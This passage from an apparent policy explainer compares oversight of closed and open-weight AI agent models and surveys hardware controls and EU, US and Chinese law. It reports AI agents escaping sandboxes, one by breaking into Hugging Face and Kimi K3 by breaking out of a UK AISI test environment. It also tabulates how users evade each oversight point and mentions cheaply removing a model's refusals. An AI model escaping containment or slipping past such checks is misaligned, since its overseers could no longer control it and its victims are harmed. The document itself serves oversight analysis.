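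In the second arrangement, the company rents GLM-5.3 from a commercial host. The host receives the same requests that Anthropic would, though its contract may limit what it keeps. It can add a filter, close the company's account, install corrected weights or stop offering the model. Z.ai doesn't see the requests unless it is the host. If the host withdraws the model, the company can rent the same weights from another host.

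In the third arrangement, GLM-5.3 runs on the company's own machines. The company alone has the trajectory and can end the run. Z.ai can publish better weights, but the company decides whether to install them.

| Power | Closed model | Open model on a commercial host | Open model on the company's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the requests | Company and developer | Company and host | Company |
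| Stop the run | Company and developer | Company and host | Company |
| Correct the model | Developer | Host, or the company if the host accepts its weights | Company |
| Withdraw the model | Developer, for everyone | Host, for its own customers | Company, for its own copies |

The same people are most likely to notice the theft in all three arrangements. The cloud provider might see a stranger using the keys, the registry might discover the bad package and warn its users, or the company's security staff might spot the outgoing connection. The company therefore loses little oversight of this kind of accident by moving the model onto its own machines. The move would matter much more if an employee deliberately used the agent to attack another company, because it would remove the only outsider who could read the requests.

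The power to withdraw a closed model also creates a risk for its honest users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A nightly job that relied on Fable 5 would have stopped, even at an American company.

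### Where oversight remains after release

When an agent runs on downloaded weights, several organisations can still see or limit part of what it does. None of them sees all of it, and an uncooperative user can avoid most of them.

| Point of oversight | What is visible there | Possible response | How an uncooperative user avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation running the harness | Every tool call, if it keeps logs | End the run, change the rules, replace the model | Runs a separate harness, or controls the organisation |
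| Permissions and sandbox | Attempts to reach files, commands and networks | Block the attempt | Runs the agent without them |
| Hosting company | Requests, volume of use, payment details | Filter requests, close the account | Changes hosts or buys hardware |
| Model hub | Uploads and downloads | Remove files, close accounts | Gets a copy elsewhere |
| Package registry | Packages that users publish and download | Remove a package, block an account | Uses a private copy of the registry |
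| Code platform | Submitted changes and account activity | Reject changes, suspend the account | Keeps the code on a private server |
| Supplier of computing power | Customer's identity and amount of hardware | Refuse to sell or rent | Uses less hardware or a middleman |

The organisation that runs the harness can see far more of what the agent does than anyone else. Its permissions and sandbox work the same way whether the weights are open or closed. In the example, the company could have kept its cloud keys out of the container where the agent installs packages, and the script would have had no keys to steal. Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to treat agents as "privileged, active participants" in the business instead of passive software.

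Sandboxes can fail, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped through a server for installing packages, the kind of connection this nightly job needs. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Kimi K3 also broke out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not then try to break into other companies' websites. The company therefore also needs a log of network connections, stored outside the sandbox so that the agent can't alter it.

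Registries and code platforms see the results of an agent's work but not how it produced them. A pull request from a private agent can look like one from a programmer. A platform can detect unusual volume, such as one account submitting 300 pull requests in a night, and a project's maintainers can reject a bad change whoever wrote it. Neither check helps if a company keeps a private project on its own server.

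A model hub can remove an altered model from its listings, which makes the model harder for casual users to find. The hub can't delete copies people have already downloaded or learn how those copies are used. Hosts have more control because they handle every request, but when a host bans a customer, the ban covers only its own service unless other hosts do the same.

An attacker who avoids all of these organisations still has to access their victims' systems. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek could have seen the hackers' requests and cut them off if they used its own service. But if they ran the downloaded weights on their own machines, investigators had to rely on traces on the victims' systems or on the hackers' mistakes.

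### Small models and control through hardware

Governments can try to control AI by controlling the chips it needs. A US rule in effect since 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of chips rented abroad. American suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The data centres must also investigate who owns their customers.

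Such a rule can slow the training of large models, but running a finished one takes far less hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so five copies would fit under a limit of 330 chips. Laguna S 2.1 can run on a desktop machine, an ordinary purchase that would not attract attention.

Such a machine is practical for long agent runs when the model has few active parameters, because it reads less from memory for each token. Laguna's 8 billion active parameters take up about 4 gigabytes at four bits each. Nvidia's DGX Spark can read 273 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 68 tokens a second. A dense model with Laguna's total of 118 billion parameters would have to read all 59 gigabytes for every token and couldn't exceed five tokens a second. If a run has 130 turns and the model writes 400 tokens in each, the writing takes at least 13 minutes with Laguna and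 more than three hours with the dense model. Neither figure includes time for reading input or running tests.

Running the largest models privately is still expensive, but smaller ones may catch up. According to The Business Times, Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. If so, a user needs roughly a third of the memory for the same ability.

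### What an honest operator gains

An honest company may oversee an agent better when it runs the model itself. It can keep complete logs without sending source code or passwords to anyone else, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July breach.

The company can also keep using the same weights. UK AISI lists this among the benefits of open models, because a provider can't change or retire a downloaded model. Suppose the company tests its agent on 200 past package updates, and the agent does worse on the same test a month later. With fixed weights, the company can rule out a silent change to the model and look for the cause in the harness, the packages or chance. But the model's weaknesses also remain, so if researchers find a new way to hijack GLM-5.3, the company has to install better weights or add its own defence.

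Outside researchers also benefit because they can examine and retrain the same weights and repeat each other's experiments. UK AISI says some of its own safety research requires access to weights. July's open letter defended outside inspection and argued that closed systems create single points of failure, according to The News' *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports the second point. However, researchers who study the weights of a model such as GLM-5.3 learn about the model in general and can't tell what a stranger's copy is doing at a given time.

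With a private model, the operator holds all four powers. An honest operator can use them to protect itself and others, but a malicious one can delete the logs, remove the sandbox and train away the refusals, and the people it attacks have no access to the system. Careless operators, who are probably common, could read the logs but never do, so nobody catches some mistakes that a closed developer's monitoring would have caught.

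### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates developers who supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, including by direct download. Most large language models count as general-purpose. The developers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer can skip the documentation by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence and publishing its weights, architecture and instructions for use, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify for this exemption. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because under the European Commission's guidelines a licence isn't free and open-source if it requires some commercial users to get a separate agreement.

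The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

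The training computation C of a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens it trained on. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, which is a realistic amount. Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 3 billion, would need about 556 trillion. A small agent model can therefore stay far below the threshold however well it performs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) likewise points out that training computation understates the abilities of mixture-of-experts models.

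### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must publish a report on the model by the time they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

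Neither law exempts open weights, but both may have little effect on them for now. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the most compute-intensive Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training by October 2026, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. Developers of the largest Chinese open models therefore probably have systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

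Congress has not passed a law on publishing weights. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its sponsors first wanted it to stop states from adding duties in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of them proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

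Zhou reports that the federal government had not generally banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. Two proposals would restrict government use of them. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using the models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models by ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The section would also cover models that others substantially derived from those developers' models by retraining them or imitating their outputs. It would probably cover SERA, even though the American non-profit Ai2 made it, because SERA is a Qwen model retrained on a GLM model's runs.

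Neither proposal would stop a private American company from running GLM-5.3. The November rule on computing power doesn't either, because it affects the supply of future models. People cited by The Business Times say the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Some foreign data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

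### China's draft export controls

China could affect open releases more directly, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical systems.

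The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and new open releases of restricted technology could get an "automatic" licence. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's statement that this would mean clearance more or less on filing. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, is less sure, since no procedure yet exists for automatic licences in technology exports, and those for goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but notes that they could later use the same mechanism to delay or block one.

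The licensing rules were still a draft in late November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Within a week, a social-media account run by Chinese state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, although its 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the proposed limit. So far, the registration requirement hasn't stopped large open releases.

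Developers may still have responded to the draft. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship private. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. If the draft did influence Tencent and Moonshot, it reduced the abilities of every downloaded copy, which no later measure could do. The reduction lasts in each copy at least until someone retrains it.

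### Which duties end at release

| Duty | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Register or license the export (China, partly draft) | Ends for technology already in the public domain |
| Protect the weights from theft (EU) | Ends in practice |
| Publish a report on the model (California) | The developer has already done this, but owes another for a substantially changed version |
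| Assess and reduce systemic risks (EU) | Continues, but the developer can't change downloaded copies |
| Report serious incidents (EU and California) | Continues, but the developer depends on others to tell it |

The EU's voluntary code of practice makes the second of these explicit, since it requires signatories to secure a model's weights only until they publish or delete them. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Z.ai could comply by deleting the GLM-5.3 files from Hugging Face and closing its own service in Europe, but the company in the example would still have the model on its machines.

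People who alter a model take on few of the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost a few thousand dollars at most, which pays for far less computation than that, so a person who uploads the altered weights would probably not have these duties.

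Operators are still responsible for harm their agents cause to others. According to Help Net Security, the Cloud Security Alliance warns that organisations without strict rules, a documented purpose and meaningful human oversight risk liability for negligence. The law on this remains unclear, and OpenAI and Hugging Face settled their dispute without establishing who should pay for damage caused by an escaped agent.
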